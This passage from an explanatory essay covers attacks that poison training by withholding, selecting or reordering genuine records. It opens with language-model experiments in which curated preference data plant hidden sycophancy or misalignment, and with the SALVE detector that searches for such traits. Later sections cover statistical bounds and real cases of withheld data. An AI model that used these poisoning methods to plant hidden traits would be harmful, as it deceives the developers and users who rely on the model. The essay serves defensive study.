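Wherever students acquired the trait, it was stronger in those that trained only a small set of added parameters than in those that updated every parameter. The DPO setting β, which holds the student close to its starting model, also had a large effect. On SHP, students barely acquired the trait at β = 0.02, and it grew stronger as β rose from 0.04 to 0.16. At 0.64, some or all of that gain disappeared. Up to a point, then, tighter limits on training strengthened the hidden effect. Feng and colleagues found that the same data can have little effect under one configuration and a strong effect under another, so a developer who tests a suspect dataset should use the settings planned for the real run.

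The table also shows that an LLS attacker has to discard more than half of the pairs, and sometimes nearly 98%. An attacker on the network could not do that unnoticed if anyone knew the original size of the dataset. The most plausible attacker is a curator, whose job is to filter data and who can describe the result as a quality selection.

Some of these experiments would fail a signature check as they stand. Hu and colleagues cut every answer to its first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Feng and colleagues did the same with the four datasets in the table, so the attacker would need the trainer to accept shortening as a legitimate processing step. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, lists shortened answers for the original animal experiments but not for the instruction-following or misalignment experiments, which come closest to an attack that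 only leaves out signed records.

All this evidence comes from language models, and the explanation relies on a regularity in how they assign probabilities to text. Nobody has shown that selecting heart traces in a similar way could plant a general tendency in a model that detects arrhythmias.

### Searching a dataset for a hidden instruction

If the trait exists only in the dataset as a whole, a detector can't find it by checking records one at a time. Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALVE that examines the whole dataset. Without changing the model's parameters, it searches for the system prompt that would make the model fit the training data best. If someone used a hidden instruction to select the data, the best-fitting prompt should resemble that instruction.

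1. SALVE places 256 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and tunes them until the model fits the preference pairs as well as possible. The result works like a prompt, but nobody can read it.
2. It asks the same model to state its system prompt in words.
3. Because the first reply is often generic, it builds the wording sentence by sentence. In each round it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, tests them on 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

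To score a recovered prompt, a language model reads it and makes five guesses about what the training will do. A second check decides whether any guess matches the real trait. The score is the share of ten such attempts that succeed. Over three runs on each of the five students, SALVE averaged 0.62 for sycophancy (uncertainty range 0.39 to 0.85) and 0.74 for misalignment (0.54 to 0.94). The ranges are wide because there were so few runs. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored zero.

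Single runs were unreliable. For sycophancy, five of the fifteen runs scored 0.1 or less, although every student had at least one run that scored 0.8 or more. A defender should therefore run the search several times and read all the results. Some of the recovered text is also invented, such as a prompt that contained "I will only compliment you" followed by a judgement about carbohydrates.

The sycophancy score may slightly overstate how well the method works. In one of the random-data runs, SALVE returned an empty prompt, and the guesser still named sycophancy in four out of ten attempts, presumably because it is a common fault in language models. The misalignment result is more convincing because the guesser would be unlikely to name an evil persona from an empty prompt.

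Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden effect. They warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, so SALVE could miss a weaker trait when a stronger one is present. SALVE also doesn't identify which records are missing. A developer who finds a suspicious prompt knows that the selection is biased, but still has to get the discarded pairs from someone who kept them.

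### Training order and deletion requests

An attacker can also do damage with a complete dataset by choosing the order in which the model trains on the records, because later batches can partly overwrite what a neural network learned from earlier ones. For example, suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn. It ends at 0.875 if the records are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, but at about 0.11 if the ones come first.

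*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) describes an attack that doesn't change any data. The attacker chooses batches whose combined effect imitates training on poisoned data. This can slow learning, undo the model's earlier progress or plant backdoors. A single pass through the data in a hostile order can be enough to do serious harm.

To change the training order, this attacker needs control of the software that feeds data to the model, or of the random numbers that shuffle it, but doesn't need a signing key or the ability to delete anything. A Merkle root over the dataset doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the order of the records in the file, not the order of training. The hospital can agree on a way to draw the shuffling order at random after it publishes the root. A training log like Liu and Sharma's, which records every batch in sequence, would then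 let an auditor check that the trainer followed that order.

*Hidden Poison* (Jimmy Di and colleagues, 2022) describes another attack, which uses deletion requests. The attacker contributes some poison records and some *camouflage* records that cancel the poison's effect. The model trains on both and passes its tests. The attacker then asks for the camouflage records to be deleted, perhaps under a privacy law. When the operator retrains the model without those records, the poison takes effect.

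Suppose the model uses the three-nearest-neighbour vote and the attacker has contributed four records close to the target, two labelled A and, slightly further away, two labelled B. The nearest three are A, A and B, so the model gives the right answer, A. When the operator deletes the two A records at the attacker's request, that deletion alone changes the answer to B, because the nearest three are now B, B and one genuine A.

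This attack requires more access than any other in this section. The attacker must first get their own records signed and accepted, which on the ward means controlling a monitor or manipulating what it measures, and must have a right to withdraw them later. Signatures let the hospital trace records to their contributor, so if a contributor asks to withdraw a few chosen records, the hospital can retrain without any of that contributor's data. This removes both the poison and the camouflage unless the attacker submitted them under different identities, so the hospital should also test the retrained model as thoroughly as a new one.

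## How much harm missing records can do

The harm depends on what someone wants to learn from the data. Some tasks firmly limit the error that missing records can cause, while in others hiding a small share of the records does at least as much damage as forging them. The simplest task is estimating a rate.

### Rates

If an attacker hides 500 of the ward's 1,000 arrhythmia records, the rate the hospital sees falls from 10% to 5.3% (500 out of 9,500). An attacker who could forge 500 extra arrhythmia records would raise the rate to 14.3% (1,500 out of 10,500).

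Forging and hiding records can shift the rate by similar amounts, but each needs only a few records in one direction and many more in the other. An attacker would have to forge 9,000 normal records to lower the rate to 5.3%, or hide 3,000 normal records to raise it to 14.3%. Because signatures prevent forging but not hiding, an attacker can still easily make a rare condition look rarer, but can't easily make it look more common.

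If the hospital knows that 500 records are missing, it can work out the extremes. If all 500 were normal, the true rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. If they were all arrhythmias, it is 10%. In general, when n records arrive, k of them show an arrhythmia and m are missing,

k / (n + m) ≤ true rate ≤ (k + m) / (n + m)

The two limits differ by m / (n + m), the share of records that are missing. Collecting more records does not narrow the range if the attacker keeps hiding 5% of them.

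If the hospital doesn't know how many records are missing, the data alone give no useful upper limit on the true rate. With 500 missing, the rate could be as high as 10%, but with 9,500 missing it could be as high as 53%. The lower limit falls towards zero as the number of missing records grows. The hospital still knows that the monitors signed at least 500 arrhythmia records, however many others are hidden, whereas if the data were unsigned, even those 500 could be made up.

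### Averages

For averages, signatures bring a gain that anyone can calculate. Suppose the full set of records has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an attacker removes a share h of them. Call the resulting shift in the mean d. The removed and remaining records together still average μ, so the removed ones must lie on the other side of μ, at an average distance of d(1 − h)/h. The variance σ² is at least as large as the part that comes from the difference between the two groups:

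σ² ≥ (1 − h) · d² + h · (d(1 − h)/h)² = d² · (1 − h)/h

Rearranging gives the limit:

|d| ≤ σ · √(h/(1 − h))

At h = 5% the limit is about 0.23 standard deviations. If heart rates on the ward have a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute, hiding any 500 records moves the average by at most 3.4 beats a minute. Some datasets reach the limit exactly. If each record counts as 1 for an arrhythmia and 0 otherwise, σ is 0.3, and hiding all 1,000 arrhythmias lowers the average by 0.3 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.1, from 10% to zero. Bell-shaped data are less vulnerable, because hiding the highest 5% lowers the average by only 0.11 standard deviations, or 1.6 beats a minute.

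Unlike hiding records, forging them can shift an average by any amount. A single forged heart rate of ten million beats per minute would raise the average of 10,000 records by about 1,000. A simple range check would catch that record, but adding 500 forged records at a barely believable 300 beats per minute would still raise an average of 75 by 10.7, about three times the largest shift that hiding 500 records could cause.

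The σ in the formula is the spread of the full set of records, but the user has only the records that remain. If a river gauge's flood readings are missing, the remaining readings will have a smaller spread, so a σ calculated from them will be too low. The user needs to get σ from another source, such as earlier years or a neighbouring gauge.

### When more data does not help

*Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* (Wang, Oliveira and Gouleakis, 2026) proves a related limit for records that each contain many measurements. The attacker can hide all the data in some unknown region that holds at most a share ε of the total. If we know only that the data's standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, this can shift the mean by at most 2σ√ε. When ε is 5%, that is 0.45σ, twice the limit from the formula above.

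They also show that when an attacker can hide some of the records, no amount of data can distinguish a small enough mean from zero. For example, on one ward, nobody's heart rate has changed since yesterday. On another, 95% of readings show no change and 5% show a rise of 20 beats per minute, so the average rise is one beat per minute. If an attacker hides that 5%, the two wards produce identical data, however many readings are collected.

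Missing records can do less harm if the data are dense around their middle. Removing 5% of the records can move the median no further than the 47.5th or 52.5th percentile of the full set. For bell-shaped heart rates, that shift is less than one beat per minute. Wang and colleagues use a condition of this kind, which requires the median to coincide with the centre in every direction, and show that the possible shift then grows in proportion to ε instead of √ε. The median doesn't help estimate the arrhythmia rate, though, because the middle record is normal whether the rate is 5% or 40%.

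The harm also depends on whether the attacker can reach every record. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) considers contamination that can mask data but not alter them, and that affects only a random share of the records. An estimate can still approach the truth as the dataset grows, even if the affected share stays fixed, because some records of every kind get through. By contrast, an attacker who can change a share ε of bell-shaped data at will causes an error of order ε whatever the sample size, according to *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026).

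Neither paper is about signatures, so applying their results to the ward is an inference. If patients are assigned to beds more or less at random, an intruder who controls one monitor out of twenty can hide up to 5% of the records but cannot hide every arrhythmia. An intruder at the central file store can choose which 5% to hide. Signing doesn't distinguish between these attacks, and the hospital would gain more from protecting the central store than any single bedside monitor.

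### Attackers who only add and attackers who only remove

Learning theorists study the broader question of whether a learner can recover the data's whole *distribution*, which gives the probability of every possible record. They measure an estimate's error by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and estimated distributions give to the same event. A class of distributions is *learnable* if some method can estimate any member of the class as closely and with as much confidence as desired, given a large enough sample.

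*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of attacker. An *additive adversary* can only mix in foreign data, and a *subtractive adversary* can only remove genuine data. Both must choose their changes before the sample is drawn. If the attacker adds or removes a share η of the data, a robust learner must keep its error below α · η, for some constant α, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

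They prove that every learnable class stays learnable against the additive adversary. The learner runs the ordinary method on every large subset of the sample. At least one subset contains no foreign data, so at least one estimate is good, and a standard selection procedure then picks an estimate nearly as good. The error is at most about twice the share of added data. Nobody could do this on the ward, where the number of ways to leave out 500 records from 10,000 has more than 850 digits, but the proof shows that learning is possible in principle.

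The same trick fails against removal, because no subset of the remaining records contains the ones that are gone. Ben-David and colleagues construct a learnable class that a subtractive adversary can make unlearnable. Each distribution in it has three parts. With numbers filled in, one member might look like this:

- 50% of the probability lies on one point that all members share.
- 49% is spread evenly over a finite set of numbers, which could be any finite set.
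- 1% lies on an identifying point, which belongs to this distribution alone and reveals which set it uses.

Without an attack, the learner only has to wait for the identifying point, which it misses less than 1% of the time in 500 draws. If the attacker erases that point, the learner has to work out the set from the numbers it sees, and the set can be far larger than any sample. For any sample size, some such set leaves an error of at least about 6%, although the attacker removed only 1%. Making the identifying point rarer still relative to the evenly spread part can raise the error to any multiple of the share removed. The full class also includes distributions in which both parts are tiny, but these do no harm because a learner that never sees an identifying point can name the shared point and be nearly right.

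Something similar could happen with real data if two heart conditions produced identical traces except for one beat in a hundred. An attacker would need little effort to hide the records containing that beat, and the conditions would then be indistinguishable.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that a class that stays learnable under removal stays learnable when the attacker can both add and remove, with the constant α rising to at most 2α + 4. They do not discuss signatures, but one can infer that against attackers who commit in advance, blocking forgery does not make any more classes of distributions learnable, though it may still reduce the error. This is consistent with the gain for averages, because total variation distance measures how much probability is misplaced and ignores how far, so one absurd forged value hardly changes it.

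The negative result has limited scope because it needs a class built around an erasable label. The separation also disappears for any class that is learnable under the strictest form of *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result. In ordinary yes-or-no classification, which is closer to what the hospital wants, learnable classes stay learnable when the data depart somewhat from the assumed pattern.

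### Attackers who have seen the data

An attacker who deletes files has usually had the chance to read them first. Theorists call such an attacker *adaptive*, and one who commits in advance *oblivious*. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that seeing the sample makes adding as dangerous as removing. Together with the earlier theorems, this gives the following answers to whether every learnable class stays learnable:

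| | Attacker commits in advance | Attacker sees the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Only adds | Yes | No |
| Only removes | No | No |

The proof reverses a removal attack. If deleting certain points makes data from distribution B look like data from distribution A, then adding such points to data from A can make it look like data from B. In the class with identifying points, an attacker could see which numbers have turned up and add the identifying point of a different set that contains all of them. The learner then has two identifying points and cannot tell which is false. An attacker who must choose a false identifying point before seeing the sample does not know which numbers will turn up, so the choice is likely to conflict with the sample.

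Lechner and colleagues reuse the class from the earlier paper and call the problem "somewhat contrived". The problem also requires infinitely many possible records, while a digital sensor can produce only finitely many. For the finite case, Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that seeing the sample gives an attacker only a limited advantage. Any method that works against an oblivious attacker also works against an adaptive one if the user collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it.

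In the proof, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so 1,000 records may have to become a trillion. The size also depends on how many different records are possible if the attacker adds records, but not if the attacker only removes them, since each record can then only be kept or dropped.

Part of this burden is unavoidable. Suppose a reserve holds 10,000 animals, a camera is equally likely to photograph any of them, and a biologist estimates the population from how often the same animal reappears. A set of 500 photographs will contain about twelve repeats. An adaptive attacker, who has seen the photographs, can delete one from each pair, about 2.5% of the total, and the biologist's estimate then has no upper limit. An oblivious attacker, who has to choose in advance, cannot know which photographs will be repeats. Blanc and Valiant prove that for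 populations of up to m, the biologist needs roughly √m photographs against the oblivious attacker and roughly m against the adaptive one.

Methods that use the data only through averages avoid this problem. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods do about as well against attackers who have seen the sample as against those who have not. The biologist's method is so vulnerable because it counts repeats, and a count of repeats is not an average over single records.

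### Choosing between two explanations

Often the user only has to decide between two possibilities, for example whether the ward's true arrhythmia rate is 10% or 6%. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) work out how much data such a decision takes when an attacker can remove records. They describe removal as "selective censoring", in which each record gets through with a probability that depends on its content. An attacker of strength ε can hide up to ε/(1 + ε) of the records, or about 4.8% when ε = 5%.

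An attacker can make a ward with an arrhythmia rate of 10% look exactly like one with a rate of 6% by hiding 4.3% of its records, all of them arrhythmias. No test can then tell the two wards apart, however long the monitors run. A test can still tell a rate of 10% from one of 4%, because hiding that many records is not enough to close the gap.

When records may have been removed, the best test limits how much any one kind of record can count. Normally a statistician multiplies the *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much more probable each record is under one explanation than under the other. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the best test puts an upper and a lower limit on each ratio. Peter Huber found the corresponding test for added and altered data in 1965.

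In this task, an attacker who can both add and remove records at strength ε makes the decision no harder, up to a constant factor in the amount of data, than one who can only remove them at slightly more than 2ε. This suggests that signatures here help at most about as much as halving ε. That can still be valuable, because a small change in ε can multiply the amount of data required.

The same sensitivity makes it risky to guess the number of missing records. Vallinayagam and colleagues give examples in which a test designed for slightly less removal than actually occurs becomes no better than a coin toss as the data grow, with its two error rates adding up to 1. Designing for too much removal is safer but can greatly increase the data required. A schedule or a signed total can supply an exact count of the missing records, which would avoid both problems.

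### Guaranteeing a model's predictions

A trained model is harder to analyse than an average, and the omission experiments measured only how often particular attacks succeed. *Certified* training instead gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The method that Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced relies on a vote:

1. A hash of each record decides which of k groups it joins. The hash depends only on that record, so removing one record does not move any other.
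2. One model trains on each group, with fixed random numbers, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. For a new case every model votes, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Removing a record changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16 for an arrhythmia. Eight removals can at worst switch eight votes, which leaves 26 to 24 and the same answer. A ninth could produce a tie. The certificate is

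⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The hospital calculates it from the data that arrived. A certificate of eight then means that if up to eight records are missing, their return would not change this prediction. The prediction could still be wrong for other reasons.

A certificate covering eight missing records falls far short of 500. With k models, the certificate can cover at most k/2 missing records, so covering 500 would take at least 1,000 models in near-perfect agreement. If 9,500 records arrived and were divided among 1,000 models, each model would train on nine or ten, and most would have no examples of arrhythmia in their training data.

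Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
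| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples. Even for digits, 509 removals are less than 1% of the training set, compared with 5% on the ward. On CIFAR-10, using more models made the certificates smaller, because each model was then too weak to agree with the others.

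Later work has improved these figures without changing their scale. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which all the models choose between the two leading answers, so models that first voted for other answers still affect the result. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct and certified answer by up to 4.7 percentage points over the best earlier method. It would change nothing on the ward, because with only two possible labels the second round repeats the first.

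*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean records to get a case right, no defence with N records can tolerate many more than N/n poisoned ones. Voting comes within a constant factor of this limit. If the conjecture holds, a learner that withstands 500 changes among 10,000 records would have to be able to get the case right from about 20 clean records. However, the conjecture concerns poisoning in general, and a defender who faces only removals might do better.

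Chen and colleagues supply some evidence for this. In their version, each model trains on a random selection of records, and they calculate a separate certificate for each kind of attack. Suppose each model trains on 100 of the 10,000 records, and 68% of such models would answer "arrhythmia" and 32% "normal". If the attacker alters a record, models trained on it may change their answer, so "arrhythmia" can lose votes to "normal". If the attacker deletes the record, the selections that contained it can no longer occur, so "arrhythmia" may lose votes but "normal" gains none. With these numbers, their general theorem guarantees the answer against 44 deletions but only 19 alterations. Levine and Feizi's method shows a similar difference, since an altered record counts as one removal plus one insertion. Chen and colleagues do not mention signatures, but a hospital that verifies them has grounds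 to use the larger figure.

Other researchers certify a single model, which avoids splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training run step by step and calculates the lowest and highest value each parameter could reach if an attacker removed, added or altered a limited number of records. If every model within those ranges gives the same prediction, that prediction is certified. The ranges can be wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the whole training run as one optimisation problem and solving it exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives exact certificates for voting models, but only against changed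 labels, which a signature over the label already prevents.

Signed data also let the hospital group records by monitor number, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the signature, and train one model per monitor. Levine and Feizi sorted images by the sum of their pixel values, but their proof works with any rule that depends only on the record itself. An attacker who hides all 500 records from monitor 7 would then change one vote out of twenty. This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody appears to have tested it on medical data. Grouping by monitor would not protect against an attacker who hides 25 arrhythmia records from each of the twenty monitors, also 500 in total, because that could change every vote.

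## Withheld records in environmental monitoring and medicine

Nobody appears to have documented a real attack that poisoned a model solely by withholding genuine records. But people have often withheld records for other reasons, and researchers have measured how this affected the conclusions others drew from the remaining records.

Not every gap is dishonest. Sometimes the law allows it, and sometimes a record gets lost by accident:

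| Why a record is missing | Air quality | Shipping | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone conceals it | An agency switches off a monitor before a smoggy day | A crew turns off its transponder to fish illegally | A company shelves a trial that went badly |
| The law allows the gap | The schedule calls for a reading only every sixth day | A small boat needs no transponder | A patient opts out of research |
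| Accident | A filter gets contaminated | A satellite misses the signal | Software leaves an allergy out of a clinical note |

The reason records are missing matters for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't change what a model learns from the remaining ones.

### Pollution monitors that stop before bad days

In September 2013, two of the three local lanes to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey were closed for five days in an act of political revenge. Traffic backed up, but an air monitor on the roof of a nearby fire station in Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment fault.

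In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) investigated whether air pollution monitors tend to stop when high pollution is expected. State and local agencies run the monitors, and the EPA uses the readings to decide whether each county meets federal air standards. A county that fails faces expensive new requirements. A monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days. Many of the agencies also forecast air quality, so they know in advance when pollution is likely to be high.

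Mu and colleagues describe the agency's choice as minimising a total cost:

p_v(r_v) + p_m(N − r_v − r_c) + c · (r_v + r_c)

Here N is the number of days, r_v and r_c are the numbers of violating and compliant days that the agency reports, and c is the cost of one reading. The function p_v is the fine for reported violations and p_m is the penalty for missing days. If both penalties rise more and more steeply, the agency reports its compliant days first. It reports everything only if

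p_m′(0) ≥ c + p_v′(n_v)

where n_v is the true number of violating days. In words, the penalty for the first missing day must be at least the cost of a reading plus the extra fine for the last violation. When the regulator ignores missing days, the left side is close to zero.

The test of the Jersey City monitor used 21 pollution alerts that officials issued between 2007 and 2014. In the seven days around an alert, the share of scheduled days with a reading was 10 percentage points below its usual 88%. On the alert day and the day before, it was almost 29 points lower. When the calculation was repeated 5,000 times with random dates in place of the alerts, only 1.4% of the runs gave a difference as large.

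The same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. It would flag about 68 by chance alone, so a flag is weak evidence against any single monitor. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss; the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, not more. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, and the test flagged 23 of the 86 monitors in the Phoenix area. Monitors in counties that had violated the federal standards were 64% more likely to be flagged than others in the same state.

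EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation, that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bad pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors would still miss the peak. That is a good reason to doubt the data, but it does not show that anyone meant to hide pollution. Mu and colleagues also tried to predict the missing days from the weather, in case storms or heat were disabling the equipment, but could not.

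They then estimated the missing fine-particle readings from other monitors within 20 miles, which was possible for 39% of the gaps. At the flagged monitors, pollution on about 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the annual average, and very dirty days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. At all the other monitors, missing and recorded days were similar, as expected if readings go missing by accident.

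Signing every reading would not have changed this outcome, because a monitor that is switched off produces nothing to sign. The EPA could already see which days were missing, but it had no rule that penalised the gaps, although it has one for power plants. If a plant's sulphur dioxide monitor captures less than 90% of the hours, the plant has to fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Plants in that programme now capture about 99.4% of hours.

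Even a complete set of accurate, signed readings can understate average pollution if polluters know the monitoring schedule. Some US monitors take a reading only once every six days, and Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air is significantly worse on the days in between. He attributes this to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days.

Closer checking of reports can reveal more violations. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme that moved pollution reports online and audited them automatically. The reports became more complete and listed more violations, even though the facilities discharged less pollution, so some of the gaps in earlier reports had probably hidden violations.

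### Ships that stop transmitting

Large ships carry a transponder for the *automatic identification system* (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Researchers and authorities also use these messages to study fishing and trade. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 for gaps that looked deliberate. They found 55,368 such gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore. These gaps hid between 3.2% and 6% of the vessels' activity, where the lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap.

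The gaps varied by type of vessel and by location. Tuna vessels that fish with large encircling nets hid up to 21% of their activity. Gaps were common near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on catch at sea, and around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing waters end. One vessel, the Oyang 77, stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. Another crew switched off the ship's transponder but left one running on the fishing gear, which exposed a transfer of catch to a cargo ship.

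Welch and colleagues also found signs of lawful motives. Many trawlers stopped broadcasting their positions off Alaska, where US authorities still track them through a separate compulsory system. Those crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna vessels often stopped broadcasting near areas with pirates.

A few ships may account for much of the problem. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,600 silent journeys off West Africa over three years, and reports that 11 ships made 73% of the journeys. That share may refer to all the journeys, an average of about 240 per ship, or only to the 1,058 made by ships registered in countries with looser oversight, an average of about 70. In either case, a patrol with few boats could start with those 11 ships.

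Many vessels that don't transmit AIS signals are breaking no rule. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) notes that AIS is compulsory only for passenger ships, other ships above 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, and those above 500 otherwise. *Maritime Activities Observed Through Open-Access Positioning Data* (2025) estimates that 21% of vessels in its Baltic study area were untracked, including vessels not required to transmit and vessels whose crews forgot to switch AIS on. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) describes a ship whose signal vanished for 23 hours near a port. Such gaps can make it hard to tell whether a ship left the bay or stayed at its mooring.

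Switching off AIS can be lawful or unlawful depending on the captain's reasons. The conservation group Oceana (2025) reported 50 Spanish fishing vessels to their government for switching it off, which European vessels may do only when there is a security risk such as piracy. Merchant ships have been crossing the Strait of Hormuz without AIS for many months, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kpler and Airbus Link Up with New Ship Surveillance System* (2026). Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, argues that the difficulty is proving afterwards that a ship switched off AIS for security rather than concealment.

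These gaps can distort conclusions drawn from the data. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2026) compared AIS records at Russian ports with satellite radar, which measures how much a port changes between passes. The two records moved together for three years before the sanctions of February 2022. Afterwards, AIS activity at Baltic and Black Sea ports fell by more than half relative to the radar (a gap of about 0.8 log points), but no such gap opened in the east. Anyone relying on AIS alone would therefore exaggerate how far Russian trade had moved east. One radar satellite failed two months before the sanctions, which reduced coverage of Russian ports, but that alone would not easily explain a gap that appeared only in the west.

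Ships can also broadcast false positions. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) follows a tanker that stopped transmitting in April 2023 and reappeared on AIS ten days later off southern China. Satellite images showed that it had never moved. The tanker had concealed its position for ten days and then broadcast a false one.

Signing AIS messages would stop one ship from transmitting under another's name. It would not stop a transponder from signing false coordinates fed into it, and it could not recover messages that the ship never sent. A signed counter in every message would help show whether a gap in the record arose because a satellite missed messages or because the crew switched the transponder off, since the counter would advance only when the transponder sent a message.

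### Unpublished antidepressant trials

In medicine, the best-known evidence of selective withholding concerns published research, not data for training models. Drug companies seeking US approval for a medicine submit their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals had published.

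The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. According to NEJM Clinician, journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 33 of those 36 were either unpublished or published as if they were positive, so 11 of the 14 published trials must have been presented as positive. Someone reading the journals would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

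If journals had reported the 51 published trials faithfully, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials out therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misreporting raised it further to 94%.

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Phend (2008), in *Efficacy Overstated for Antidepressants*, reports that the published effects were 32% too large overall, and between 11% and 69% too large for individual drugs. The bias was hard to see from the published trials alone. A common check is to look for small trials with suspiciously good results, because small disappointing trials are the easiest to leave unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no such pattern in the published results for the 12 drugs. It also notes that every fluoxetine trial had been published, yet the drug's effect was 10%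 smaller in the FDA's data.

Companies benefit when unfavourable results stay out of journals, but the comparison cannot show who kept them out. Sponsors may not have submitted the papers, or editors may have rejected them.

Dirk Eyding and colleagues at a German government-backed institute found an even larger gap for reboxetine, another antidepressant. Their 2010 analysis covered 13 trials, and 74% of the 4,098 patients were in trials whose results had not been published. The manufacturer, Pfizer, supplied most of the missing results only after the institute said it could not confirm any benefit without them. The published trials alone had overstated the drug's advantage over a placebo by up to 115% and its performance against a common class of antidepressants by up to 23%, and had understated its harms. Eyding and colleagues concluded from all the data that the drug was ineffective overall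 and potentially harmful.

These percentages do not apply to machine learning, where a training set may contain millions of records and a model estimates more than one average. But in both cases, whoever chooses the records already knows what they contain. A model trained only on published trials to predict how well patients respond to antidepressants would presumably also overestimate their response.

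Signing every patient's results would not have revealed the missing trials. Finding those required a list of trials that did not depend on publication, such as the FDA's files or a public trial register. Signatures could have helped with the 11 misreported trials if readers could see the signed data and a signed plan stating which result each trial was meant to measure.

### Patients who opt out

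Patients can lawfully keep their records out of training data. The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, gives people the right to opt out of secondary use of their health records, which includes research and training algorithms. They do not have to give a reason and can change their minds later, although member states may make exceptions for certain public purposes. Most of the rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029, so it is too early to know who will opt out.

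Older studies suggest that people who withhold their records differ from those who share them, but not in a predictable way. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which researchers had asked 161,604 patients for permission to use their medical records. About two thirds agreed. Patients who agreed often differed from those who did not in age, sex, income or health, but the direction and size of the difference varied between studies.

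Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that 6.9% of patients enrolled in a Canadian stroke registry died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not enrol. If half of all patients had enrolled, the overall death rate would have been about 14%, twice the rate in the registry. Patients could be missing without having refused, for example because they were too ill to consent or died before anyone asked.

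An opt-out system should lose far fewer people than one that needs everyone's signed consent. In England, roughly one patient in twenty has opted out of secondary use. Suppose that 5% of the ward's patients opted out, and that arrhythmias appeared in 20% of their records but 10% of the ward's records overall. The arrhythmia rate in the remaining records would fall only to about 9.5%. The damage would be greater if most of those who left had the same rare condition, because the model might have almost no examples of it.

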